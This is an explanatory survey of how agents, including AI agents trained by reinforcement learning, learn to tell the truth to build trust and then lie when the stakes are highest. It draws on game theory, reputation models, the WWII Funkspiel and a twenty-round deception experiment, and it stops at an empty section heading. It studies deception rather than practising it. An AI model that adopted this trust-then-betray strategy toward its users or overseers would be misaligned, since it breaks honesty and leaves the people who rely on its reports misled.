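# Learned deception in multi-agent games: telling the truth to build trust before a lie

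## What it means to build trust before a lie

Learned deception is misleading behaviour that an artificial agent develops through training rather than from a programmer's instructions. In games with many rounds, an agent can tell its partner the truth until the partner comes to rely on what it says, then lie in the round where the most is at stake. People used this tactic long before computers existed, and economists study it under the heading of reputation. It interests AI researchers because an agent trained only to raise its score may discover it on its own.

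In the Second World War, the Germans tried this tactic by radio. From late 1941, their counter-intelligence services broke into a Soviet spy network in western Europe, which they named the Rote Kapelle (Red Orchestra), and persuaded some of the agents they caught to work for them. They then kept up the network's reports to Moscow. In the usual account, they made the early reports accurate and important so that Moscow would still trust the source when a false report could do the most harm, such as before an offensive. The Germans called this kind of operation a *Funkspiel*, or radio game.

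The CIA's *CARETINA's History of the Sonderkommando Rote Kapelle* (1959) consists mainly of a report by Heinz Pannwitz, the Gestapo officer who took over the Paris end of the operation in 1943. He wrote from memory, and the CIA officers who forwarded his text warned that he was inclined to flatter the Gestapo. According to Pannwitz, the Germans at first used the captured radios to pass deception to Moscow as fast as they could and to hunt down the remaining agents. The reports were dull because the army released only trivial details for them. Pannwitz argued for giving Moscow facts, as many and as interesting as Germany could risk, "to build up the enemy's faith in his 'real' success". He needed permission from the top for this, since the military treated every soldier's whereabouts as a secret. He later claimed that 90% of what Moscow received was true when it was sent, even if it stayed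 true for only a few days or weeks.

It is much less certain that Moscow believed it. Ivan Bolchakov, an officer of Soviet military intelligence, reviewed the messages in June 1943 and judged 23 of 63 good enough and only four valuable, though most of that traffic probably predates Pannwitz's change of policy. British investigators thought that the network's two leading agents had warned Moscow through the French Communist Party. The CIA officers added that the large share of facts might explain why Moscow kept the line open even if it suspected German control. A receiver can keep listening to a source it no longer trusts because the true reports are still useful.

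### The parts of the strategy

An agent follows a truth-then-lie strategy when it sends a run of true messages (the truthful phase), which raises the other side's trust, and then sends a false message in a round that counts for more than the others (the key round).

The sender is the player who knows the state, a fact hidden from the receiver, such as which of two roads a convoy will take or which side of a coin came up. The sender reports the state in a message, and the receiver acts on it. The stakes of a round are how much it counts toward the players' final scores. Trust here means the probability the receiver assigns to the next message being true. An observer can infer it from the receiver's actions or ask the receiver for it.

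Trust of this kind needs feedback. If the receiver never learns whether earlier messages were true, the sender cannot build a record of honesty, and if those messages concerned nothing that mattered, the record is thin. Pannwitz was objecting to such a thin record when he complained about lifeless reports. A sender whose interests run against the receiver's also loses something each time it helps the receiver act correctly, and it recovers that loss only if a later lie earns more than it would have earned without the preparation.

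Most of the games below are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a very small one. The sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and the receiver has to bet on it. Usually the sender gains when the bet is right. In one round in ten, it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the sender can tell which rounds these are. Even if the sender lies in those rounds and tells the truth in the rest, the receiver can't do better than follow its messages.

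In this game too, a rare lie is profitable because the sender usually tells the truth, but the game has only one step. The receiver relies on the message because it knows the odds that the message is true, not because the sender has earned its trust through earlier behavior. A sender using a truth-then-lie strategy has to earn that trust during play.

Artificial agents usually learn such behaviour through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the other players are copies of the same agent, so it improves against opponents that are also improving. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) cites a negotiating agent that learnt to deceive from self-play without being designed to.

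### What it is easily confused with

In this section, a lie is a message that the sender believes is false and sends so that the receiver will act on it as if it were true. In a game where the sender has seen the state, a lie is easy to establish because the sender saw one thing and reported another. Reports on AI agents often group lies with several other kinds of conduct that leave the receiver worse informed or worse off.

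Withholding information is the mildest form of deception. The sender stays silent or tells only part of what it knows, and everything it does say may be true. A player who never mentions its plan to attack has withheld the plan but has not lied about it. A long silence before the attack doesn't count as a truthful phase, because it gives the receiver no messages to check.

A bluff misrepresents the player's strength or situation within a single round, as when a poker player raises on a poor hand. It works because players also raise on good hands, and the opponent cannot tell which kind the player holds. A reputation for cautious play may help a bluffer, but a bluff can work without one.

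In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, the deception starts with the first move. A werewolf may make dozens of correct statements about who voted for whom, but these don't amount to a truthful phase, because it poses as a villager throughout and its role is the one fact that matters. A truth-then-lie sender also hides that it will lie when lying benefits it, but it does so by first telling the truth about the same matter it will later lie about.

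Broken promises are the hardest cases to classify in practice. A promise is about the player's own future action, so it cannot be checked against any fact when it is made. A player might announce that it will support an ally and then attack instead. It lied if it was already planning the attack when it spoke, but it may have meant what it said and changed its mind when the board changed. The moves look the same either way, so only evidence about the player's plans when it spoke can distinguish a lie from a change of mind.

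An agent can also tell several truths and then a lie by chance. One that flips a coin each time to decide whether to lie will begin with four truths followed by a lie in 1 of 32 games, about 3%. For an agent that tells the truth 80% of the time, the figure is about 8%, the highest for any constant rate of honesty. Anyone who searches a few hundred games for this pattern will find examples, even among agents that ignore what happened before.

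### Three questions for every case

Whether a particular agent built trust in order to abuse it therefore depends on three questions.

A truthful phase before a lie may be learned, imposed or merely observed. Experimenters sometimes program or instruct a sender to be honest for the opening rounds. The result may show how far a receiver can be led, but it is not evidence that an agent would find the strategy itself, because the designers supplied it. In other cases the agent was free to lie from the start, happened not to, and lied later. Its early truths look like preparation to someone who already knows about the later lie. To call the phase learned, one needs reason to think that training produced it, and did so because of the reward the later lie earned.

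Truthful messages build trust only if they make the receiver act on the critical message more readily than it would have without them. Four rounds of honesty make no difference to a receiver that believes every message from the start, or to one that always ignores messages. The fact that a receiver kept listening is weak evidence that its trust increased, as the case of Moscow suggests.

If an agent tells the truth to build trust for a later lie, it should lie in the round with the highest stakes, where being believed gains it the most. If the experimenters move that round from fifth to eighth, the lie should move too. This test is inconclusive when the highest-stakes round is also the last, because a player with no later rounds to protect has a reason to lie whatever the stakes.

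The Funkspiel meets these standards rather poorly. Its truthful phase was deliberate, at least once Pannwitz had his way, but it is doubtful that trust rose. His larger aim was to set the Soviet Union against its Western allies, and the CIA officers say he pursued it with a mix of factual and slanted reports about those allies, which is a much looser pattern than a series of truths followed by one lie.

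### Trained agents, prompted agents and intention

"Learned" means different things for trained and prompted agents. A trained agent has played the game thousands or millions of times, and the game's rewards have shaped its behaviour. If it tells the truth until the key round, researchers can ask which rewards led it to do so, then change the stakes and train it again. A prompted agent is a ready-made language model that is given the rules in words and has not been trained on rewards from the game. Its early honesty may come from a general habit of answering truthfully, and its later lie from stories of betrayal in its training text or a hint in the instructions. It may also reason its way to the strategy during play, but that would show what the model can work out or imitate and leave open what reinforcement in such games produces. Some systems fall in between, such as a language model trained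 further on the game, and researchers then have to ask which part of the training produced the behaviour.

An agent can learn a strategy without anything like a human intention. A simple agent could consist of a table that stores, for each round, the average score that followed a truth and the average score that followed a lie. The agent picks the option with the higher average and updates the table after each game. If truths in rounds one to four have tended to come before a large gain in round five, the table can end up favouring truth in the first four rounds and a lie in the fifth. The agent has then learnt to build trust and exploit it without any thought about the receiver. Whether more elaborate agents have something that should be called intention is a harder question, but the behaviour can be described and tested without answering it.

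### A definition that can be tested

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors have proposed a definition of deception for artificial agents. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, a sender S deceives a target T about a proposition when S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. The definition is usable because it defines both belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for choosing its policy, so that it would be content with some other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

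Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending, but would be attacked and score 1 if it honestly retreated.

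All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak:

- The target believes that the signaller is strong, since it holds back exactly as it would if it had seen strength, and it would attack if it had seen weakness. The belief is false.
- The signaller intends the target to hold back. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points.
- The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it had observed.

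Oddly, by the same test the signaller does not believe that it is weak either, although it has seen that it is. Under this definition, a belief is a pattern in what an agent does, so a policy that ignores a fact counts as having no belief about it.

Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple learner as the signaller against a target with a fixed policy, and it learnt to always defend. It learnt the honest policy instead when they removed the influence of its move on the target's decision during training. So the prospect of influencing the target's decision produced the deception.

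Ward and colleagues had earlier tried to define deception without beliefs or intentions, because attributing these to machines is contentious. Under that definition, a sender has an incentive to deceive if it gains by influencing the target through what the target knows about some fact, and the target would have acted differently had it observed the fact. The definition is deliberately broad and includes omissions, and even cases where the sender denies the target information that the sender itself lacks. That breadth suits a safety standard, but a study of when agents start to lie needs a definition that separates lying from withholding information.

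The war game is a one-step bluff, so the three-part definition has to be extended to cover a truthful phase. During that phase, the receiver's beliefs about the state are true, so the sender isn't deceiving it about the state. But the receiver may also come to act as if the sender always tells the truth. If the sender encourages this in order to influence the later decision, it deceives the receiver about itself, even though all its messages are true. The definition fits this case imperfectly because it doesn't allow for degrees of belief, and a receiver that gives the next message an 80% chance of being true does not act quite as it would if it were sure.

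The test for intention applies better here. Experimenters could fix the receiver's behaviour in the key round, so that it follows the message regardless of what happened earlier, and then retrain the sender. If the sender stops telling the truth in the early rounds, it had been doing so to build trust. If it still tells the truth, it had some other reason to be honest.

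## Why a sender with opposed interests would tell the truth: cheap talk, signalling and reputation

A sender that plays only once has no later round to prepare for, so it has reason to tell the truth only if doing so benefits it immediately. Economists call its messages cheap talk because sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot verify them when they arrive. Whether the receiver should act on such a message depends on what the sender would gain by misleading it.

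### One round with partly shared interests

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The sender learns a number, the state, and sends a message about it. The receiver then picks an action, which determines both players' payoffs. In the usual textbook case, the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver loses the square of the distance between the action and the state. The sender loses the square of the distance between the action and a slightly higher target, the state plus a fixed bias b. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of spending on a public project, where the informed party always wants to spend a little more than the project needs. With b = 1/10, a sender who knows that the state is 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4.

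An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium here, because if the receiver believed exact figures, the expert would add 0.1 to each of them. Vaguer messages can be part of an equilibrium because they leave no room for a small exaggeration.

Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", and changes from one to the other at a cut-off c. The receiver's best reply to "low" is the middle of the lower interval, c/2. Its best reply to "high" is the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. An expert who sees exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action it wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two replies:

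c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

For b = 1/10, the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert that sees 0.3 wants 0.4, and both actions are 0.25 away from that. At 0.29 the expert wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". At 0.31 it says "high". No expert gains by sending the wrong message, and every message is true, though imprecise.

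Both players are better off than they would be in silence. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. A third message is impossible, however, because the same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the line is only 1 long. Halving the bias allows three messages, and once b reaches ¼ even two are impossible. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

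There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The sender has no reason to choose messages carefully when the receiver ignores them, so the receiver has no reason to start listening. Sobel points out that this can happen even when the players' interests are identical.

### Directly opposed interests

When the sender's gain is the receiver's loss, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver learns nothing useful from the message. Suppose a convoy is equally likely to use the left or the right road, and the sender knows which. The receiver picks a road to watch, scoring 1 if it picks correctly and −1 if it does not, and the sender's score is the reverse. If the convoy were more likely to be on the left when the sender said "left", the receiver would watch the left road. The sender would then say "left" when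 the convoy was on the right, the receiver would start to read the word the other way, and the sender would switch again.

In equilibrium, no message can shift the odds away from even. The receiver can average 0 by ignoring the messages, and the sender can hold it to 0 by choosing them at random, so every equilibrium gives the receiver exactly 0. A message that shifted the odds would let the receiver average more than that.

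A known enemy doesn't lie every time, because if it did, the receiver could always be right by doing the opposite of what it heard.

### The friend and the enemy

This result changes when the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this case in repeated dealings. The sender may be a friend, which shares the receiver's interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are directly opposed. In the terms of later reputation models, the friend is an honest type and the enemy is an opportunist with a particularly strong motive to lie.

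The convoy game shows the steps if the two players repeat it with a new convoy each round and stakes that vary between rounds, and the receiver learns the true road after each round. In a round with stakes x, the players win or lose x instead of 1. The appropriate solution is a sequential equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at every point and updates its beliefs consistently with the strategies.

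The sender's reputation is the probability λ that the receiver gives to facing a friend. Let τ be the probability that an enemy would tell the truth in the present round. After a true message, Bayes' rule raises the reputation from λ to

λ / [λ + (1 − λ)τ].

If the sender's reputation starts at 0.5 and an enemy would tell the truth 60% of the time, the reputation rises to 0.63 after one true message, then to 0.74, 0.82 and 0.89. If an enemy would certainly tell the truth, τ is 1 and the reputation stays at 0.5. A record of honesty persuades a rational receiver only to the extent that an enemy would have been likely to lie.

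Reputation, λ, also differs from trust in the next message. Trust includes the chance, τ, that an enemy tells the truth this time, so it equals λ + (1 − λ)τ. In the example, trust is 0.93 before the fourth message. If an enemy is certain to lie in the fifth round, trust drops to 0.89 for that round, even though reputation has just gone up. The receiver still follows the message, and is right to do so, because the sender is probably a friend.

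A friend never sends a false message, so a single one reduces the sender's reputation to zero. Later truths can't raise it again, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Both players now know that they are enemies, and every remaining round is the one-round game in which only babbling is possible, so the enemy can deceive the receiver only once.

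The enemy has to decide when to lie. If the receiver believes a truthful message in a round with stakes x, the enemy loses x where a lie would have gained it x, so telling the truth leaves it 2x worse off in that round. It should keep telling the truth as long as its reputation is worth more than that in later rounds. Against a receiver that follows every message until it catches a lie, an enemy that first lies in a given round ends up with the stakes of that round minus the stakes of all earlier rounds. If four rounds have stakes of 1 and the fifth has stakes of 10, waiting for the fifth yields 10 − 4 = 6, while lying in the first yields 1. If the fifth round had stakes of only 4, waiting would yield nothing and the enemy would lie straight away. When all rounds have equal stakes, a sender whose interests always oppose the receiver's never gains from a truthful phase. A sender whose interests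 only occasionally clash with the receiver's loses less by telling the truth early on, so a smaller later gain can justify it.

A rational receiver makes it harder for an enemy to build trust before lying. If the receiver expects every enemy to lie in the fifth round, it will follow the message in that round only if the sender's reputation is at least ½ by then. An enemy that starts below ½ can't reach that level by always telling the truth in earlier rounds, because if every enemy did the same, truthful messages would leave the reputation unchanged. In equilibrium, enemies must sometimes lie in the early rounds, when the stakes are small, so that a clean record raises the reputation. The exact probabilities of lying depend on the stakes in every round, and calculating them requires working backward from the last one.

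Sobel writes that a person becomes credible by consistently giving information that is both accurate and valuable. The information has to be valuable because an enemy loses almost nothing by telling trivial truths, so any enemy would tell them. This is why dull reports like the early ones in the Funkspiel add so little to a source's credibility.

How much reputation a sender needs before it can deceive depends on what a mistake costs the receiver. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, works this out for an expert, such as a repairman, who earns a fee whenever a customer accepts a treatment. An honest expert recommends the treatment only when the customer needs it. An opportunist recommends it always. Let π be the probability that the treatment is unnecessary, v the customer's gain from a treatment it needs, and w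 its loss from one it does not. The customer should accept a recommendation only if the probability of an honest expert is at least

1 − (1 − π)v / (πw).

If 60% of treatments are unnecessary and the gain and the loss are equal, the reputation threshold is one third. Below it, a single encounter produces only babbling. Over many encounters, in which customers can read about each other's experiences, an opportunist can build its reputation past the threshold by giving honest advice and then start recommending unnecessary treatments. It prefers accurate customer feedback while its reputation is growing and less accurate feedback once it has a reputation to exploit.

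### Lies that pass for honest mistakes

In the convoy game, a single lie exposes the enemy because a friend is never wrong. Financial advisers, journalists and company insiders are often wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to senders whose private information is unreliable. The receiver can see that a message was false, but cannot tell whether the sender believed it.

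Suppose an honest adviser is wrong 20% of the time and the public expects an opportunist to send false messages half of the time. If an adviser with a reputation of 0.8 makes a false prediction, its reputation falls to 0.62, whereas in Sobel's game it would fall to zero. One correct prediction raises it to 0.72, and a second to 0.80. An opportunist can then lie again. Bénabou and Laroque found that insiders can move prices repeatedly in this way without the public ever fully finding them out. They concluded that if nobody can easily check whether an announcement was truthful, regulators may have to restrict trading by insiders, because the fear of losing credibility will not be enough to keep them honest.

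The sender therefore alternates between rebuilding its reputation and exploiting it, instead of betraying the receiver once as in Sobel's game. Any one run of true statements followed by a false one might come from an honest adviser who had bad luck.

Both models assume that the honest type tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets it choose whether to do so. In this two-round game, a good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always wants the action to be as high as possible. Each sees a noisy signal of whether the state is 0 or 1, then reports 0 or 1. In the last round neither has a reputation to protect, so the good adviser reports honestly and the biased one always reports 1. A good reputation from the first round is useful here because the decision-maker responds more strongly to a report of 1 from an adviser it trusts. If the adviser's information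 is right 80% of the time, the decision-maker sets the action at 0.6 after that report when it thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be good, and at about 0.75 when it thinks the likelihood is 90%.

That value distorts what advisers say in the first round. Because a biased adviser says "1" more often, anyone who says "1" loses reputation, even if it turns out to be true, and anyone who says "0" gains. A good adviser who expects to matter in the second round may therefore say "0" against her own evidence. Morris's examples include a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If the second round matters enough, the good adviser's caution leaves the first-round advice with no information. She lies early so that people will believe the truth later, which reverses the usual order of building trust with the truth before lying. An early lie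 therefore does not prove hostile motives, at least where reputation depends more on what a sender says than on whether it was right.

### A true message as a costly signal

In another economic account, people with conflicting interests communicate through messages that are costly to send. In Michael Spence's model of education, workers know how able they are and employers do not. Cheap talk is useless here because every worker wants the higher wage and would claim to be able. A degree can still distinguish able workers from less able ones, even if it teaches nothing, provided that able workers find it easier to obtain. If a degree raises the wage by 10 and costs an able worker 6 and a less able one 12, only the able worker gets one. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the signal reveals the worker's type. If the less able worker's cost were 8, both would get the degree and it would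 reveal nothing, which economists call pooling. The assumption that higher types find higher signals easier to send is called the single-crossing condition. It is usually what makes a separating equilibrium possible, and Sobel describes its central place in the theory.

A truth-then-lie sender can send messages for free, but telling the truth can still require a sacrifice, as in signalling. An honest type gives up nothing by telling the truth, while an opportunist gives up what it would have gained by lying, which is 2x in the convoy game. In return, the opportunist can use its reputation in later rounds.

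If 2x is more than the opportunist could gain later from any reputation, it lies now, and only the honest type sends a true message in this round. This happens when a round with stakes of 10 comes before a last round with stakes of 1, for example. If 2x is less than the opportunist's reputation will gain it later, it imitates the honest type, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type from the message. The early rounds of the 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 schedule are like this for an enemy that starts with a good reputation, because telling the truth in the first round gives up 2 and preserves a gain of 7. Between these cases the opportunist mixes truth and lies, and each true message raises its reputation somewhat. Honesty is therefore most informative when the current stakes are high compared with all the stakes still to come, which is also when the receiver loses most if it is wrong about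 the sender.

Truth-telling differs from a degree in one important way. A student pays for an education whatever employers think of it, but an opportunist that tells the truth gives up the gain from lying only if the receiver would have believed the lie. If the receiver gives its messages no weight, telling the truth sacrifices nothing and so proves nothing, and the sender cannot win the receiver's trust this way.

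Lying can also have a direct cost, such as a fine or a bad conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to the one-round model, which makes the message a costly signal. The convoy enemy bears no cost for lying, so its only incentive to tell the truth comes from later rounds.

### Patient senders that stay mostly honest

Future rounds in which the receiver still trusts the sender may be worth more to the sender than any lie. In Sobel's model, the enemy loses whatever the receiver gains, and it plays toward a round that matters more than the rest. A sender has less reason to betray the receiver if their interests conflict less, the game has no last round, and the sender cares almost as much about the future as about the present.

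*A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) examines a patient player, such as a firm, that deals with a long succession of customers who each buy once. Before each sale, the firm announces what it will do. The firm may be an honest type, which keeps its word whenever it can, or an opportunist, which does as it likes. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past.

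In one example, high quality is cheap to produce in half of the periods and expensive in the rest. A firm that customers trust earns 1 from delivering high quality when it is cheap and loses 1 when it is expensive, so it would average 0 if it always delivered high quality. If it truthfully announces when quality will be high, it sells only in those periods and averages ½. The firm could earn 2 in any one period by promising high quality and delivering low, but that would damage its record.

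Fudenberg and colleagues proved that a sufficiently patient firm of either type can get nearly the payoff it would get if it could bind itself in advance. Customers will disregard its promises only in periods when they think an opportunist is quite likely to break them. Each promise the firm keeps in such a period improves its reputation, so these periods cannot make up much of its future. The proof requires that any action might occasionally be impossible, as when a contractor falls ill, and that the firm usually knows in advance what it can do.

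The theorem sets a lower limit on payoffs but does not determine how honestly the firm behaves. It also concerns promises about actions. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a reputation for reporting facts truthfully does not give the same guarantee, because in some equilibria customers stay away whatever the firm reports.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, looked at behaviour directly in a game about reporting facts. A health agency wants the public to take precautions at all times, but the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. Suppose the risk is high 30% of the time. A fully honest agency would get precautions in 30% of periods. An agency that could commit to a rule would do better by also issuing false warnings in three sevenths of the low-risk periods. Half of its warnings would then be true, just enough for the public to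 follow them, so it would get precautions in 60% of periods. Its reports would still be true 70% of the time.

Even if the agency cannot commit, it can come close to this by imitating a type known for that degree of honesty. When its reputation is extremely high, it gives a false warning whenever the risk is low, and the public believes it. At lower levels, it chooses at random between true and false reports, and generally tells the truth more often when its reputation is weaker. The more patient it is, the longer it stays close to the ideal mixture. Mathevet and colleagues proved this last point by assuming that a better reputation makes lying more likely, and their computations largely support that assumption. They also cite an earlier result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that such a sender eventually loses its reputation, but for a patient sender this happens too late to affect its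 total payoff much.

A sender can therefore lie regularly without first building trust in order to betray it. Its behavior resembles that of Sobel's enemy, who uses a good reputation to deceive, only when its reputation is very high.

Repeated contact doesn't always make a sender more honest. According to Özyurt, an opportunistic seller can do no better than tell the truth when its customers know it is opportunistic and each buy only once, but it can deceive a single permanent customer indefinitely. Because a permanent customer benefits from future advice, the seller can offer a long enough stretch of honesty later if the customer overlooks occasional deceptions, and the customer may have no better alternative.

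All these receivers learn something about whether earlier messages or promises were good. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies receivers who see past messages but never the facts. If a forecaster warns of storms on 30% of days, such a receiver can't tell from its record whether it is reporting real storms or warning at random. Luo and Wolitzky showed that a patient sender can still build a useful reputation if it strictly prefers the honest way of issuing that many warnings to every other way. For a large class of message policies, a small loss from lying is enough to create this preference. A sender with opposed interests would rather warn on calm days, so counting its warnings does not protect the receiver.

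### Starting small

A receiver with some control over the stakes may be able to protect itself. The economist Joel Watson studied partnerships in which each side doubts the other's motives, and showed why they might begin with small projects and enlarge them gradually. A partner that means to cheat may then do so while the other has little to lose.

This advice is only half right for the convoy game, because a small start followed by one very important round rewards the enemy for telling the truth at first. The enemy's choice depends on how fast the stakes grow. If it waits one more round to lie, it gives up the present stakes, loses the same amount again by telling the truth, and then wins the next round's stakes. Against a receiver that believes the enemy until it lies, waiting is better for the enemy only if the stakes more than double. If the stakes go 1, 2, 4, 8, the enemy is indifferent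 about when to lie. If they rise by half each time, it lies in the first round, and the receiver loses 1 and stops believing it. An enemy with a milder conflict of interest gives up less by waiting, so the receiver would have to raise the stakes more slowly.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed a game of repeated cheap talk in which the players decide how to spread a fixed total of stakes over the rounds. Unlike in Sobel's game, the sender's interests are known and the receiver may secretly be biased. A biased receiver wants accurate information so that it can take an action the sender dislikes. If it does this openly, the sender will tell it nothing more, so it has a reason to behave well for a time.

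If the possible bias is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor, the stakes rise over time in the equilibrium that is best for both players. When the possible conflict is greater, the stakes start smaller and grow faster. They rise at a rate that keeps a biased receiver indifferent between behaving well and revealing its bias, and it chooses between the two at random. Each good action improves its reputation enough for the sender to keep telling the truth.

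This schedule is meant to keep information flowing, and exposing the biased receiver early would defeat that purpose. Even the sender prefers to keep communicating with a biased receiver, because the bias hurts the sender equally whether or not the receiver is informed, and an informed action at least reflects the facts. But in the last round, a biased receiver no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it takes the action it wanted all along.

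## A twenty-round game worked through: equilibrium, credulous receivers and what people did

Sobel's theory assumes that receivers reason perfectly about when an enemy would lie. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested how people actually reason by having students play a version of his game in which one round counts for much more than the others. The game is small enough to work out by hand what each strategy earns, so we can compare the students' choices with those of perfectly rational players.

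### The game

A sender and a receiver play 20 rounds together. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees it and reports 0 or 1, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks a number a anywhere between 0 and 1 and learns the true state s. Every round has a weight w of 1 except round 5, the key round, which has a weight of 5 in the baseline version and 10 in a variant. The scores for a round are:

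receiver: w × [1 − (a − s)²]

opportunist: w × (a − s)²

The two scores always add up to w, so the players' interests are directly opposed. But some senders, 20% in the baseline and 10% in another variant, are machines that always tell the truth. They serve as the honest type, and the receiver does not know whether it faces one.

Because the formulas use squares, the receiver's action measures its trust in the message. Suppose the receiver thinks the message is false with probability q and picks an action at distance d from it. Its expected loss is (1 − q)d² + q(1 − d)², which is smallest when d equals q. A receiver that hears "1" and picks 0.7 therefore shows a doubt of 0.3, or a trust of 0.7, at least if it considers only the present round. The opportunist earns d² for a true message and (1 − d)² for a false one, each multiplied by the weight.

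As in Sobel's game, one false message permanently exposes an opportunist. From then on, the receiver does best to pick ½ whatever it hears, and the opportunist earns a quarter of each round's weight whether it lies or not.

### What rational players would do

The game has a single sequential equilibrium. With 20% machines and a key round of weight 5, these are its values for as long as the sender has not lied:

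| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an opportunist lies | 0.482 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.203 | 1 |
| Receiver's doubt | 0.386 | 0.309 | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.354 |

The probability that an opportunist follows the truth-then-lie strategy is therefore

0.518 × 0.542 × 0.613 × 0.797 × 1 ≈ 0.137,

or about 14%. The other 86% of opportunists tell their first lie earlier.

One of the two conditions that produce these numbers is that the receiver's doubt must match the real chance of a lie. In round 1, 80% of senders are opportunists and 48.2% of those lie, so the chance of a lie is 0.386. Out of every 100 senders, 20 machines and about 11 opportunists reach round 5 without having lied. All the remaining opportunists lie in that round, so the chance of a lie is about 11 out of 31, or 0.354.

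The opportunist must also earn the same whenever it tells its first lie, since otherwise it would not be willing to choose at random. If it lies in round 1, its score over five rounds is

0.614² + 3 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 ≈ 2.38.

If it waits for round 5, its score is

0.386² + 0.309² + 0.204² + 0.083² + 5 × 0.646² ≈ 2.38.

First lies in rounds 2, 3 and 4 also come to 2.38.

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), an earlier version of the study, explains why the strategy must be fairly rare among rational players. If more senders followed it than stayed truthful through round 5, a receiver who had heard four truths would lean towards the opposite of the fifth message, and an opportunistic sender would then do better by telling the truth.

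An experiment can test several predictions of the equilibrium. A heavier key round makes waiting more attractive, so raising its weight to 10 should increase use of the strategy to 18%. With only 10% machines, a clean record is less persuasive, so use of the strategy should fall to 7.5%. Every receiver should become more cautious in round 5. Ending the game after round 5 should make no difference, since nothing after that round affects the earlier choices.

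### The coarse receiver

A less careful receiver might know how often human senders lie but not consider when they lie. Ettinger and Jehiel's "coarse" receiver believes that every human sender has a 50% chance of lying in each round, whatever has happened before. Apart from that mistake, it updates its beliefs correctly.

Under this belief, a human sender has a 50% chance of telling the truth in any round and a machine is certain to do so. Each true message therefore doubles the odds that the sender is a machine. They start at 1 to 4 and go to 1 to 2, then even, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 by the start of round 5. The receiver's doubt is half the probability that the sender is human. With α for the share of machines, its doubt in round k after only true messages is

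(1 − α)(½)ᵏ / [α + (1 − α)(½)ᵏ⁻¹].

With 20% machines, this gives 0.40, 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10 in rounds 1 to 5. (One passage of the 2021 article prints 5/26 for round 4, but the formula gives 1/6.) The coarse receiver is least suspicious just when a rational receiver would become wary again.

An opportunist who tells this receiver four truths and then lies in round 5 scores

0.40² + 0.33² + 0.25² + 0.17² + 5 × 0.90² = 0.16 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 4.05 ≈ 4.41.

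One who lies in round 1 scores

0.60² + 3 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 0.36 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 2.36.

Telling the first lie in round 2, 3 or 4 yields slightly less than that. By waiting, the opportunist gives up about 0.75 points over the first four rounds and gains 2.80 in the fifth.

Against the coarse receiver, waiting to lie is better once the weight of round 5 exceeds only about 1.3. Against the fully trusting receiver of the convoy game, the fifth round had to be worth more than five times each of the others. The threshold is lower here because the coarse receiver starts out doubtful, and an opportunist gives up little by telling the truth to someone who only half believes it. In round 1, the opportunist gets 0.16 for telling the truth and 0.36 for lying.

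The coarse receiver's belief about human senders can be correct on average, but the receiver goes wrong by ignoring when they lie. For example, a sender who tells the truth for five rounds and then lies for five has lied half the time.

### How the experiment worked

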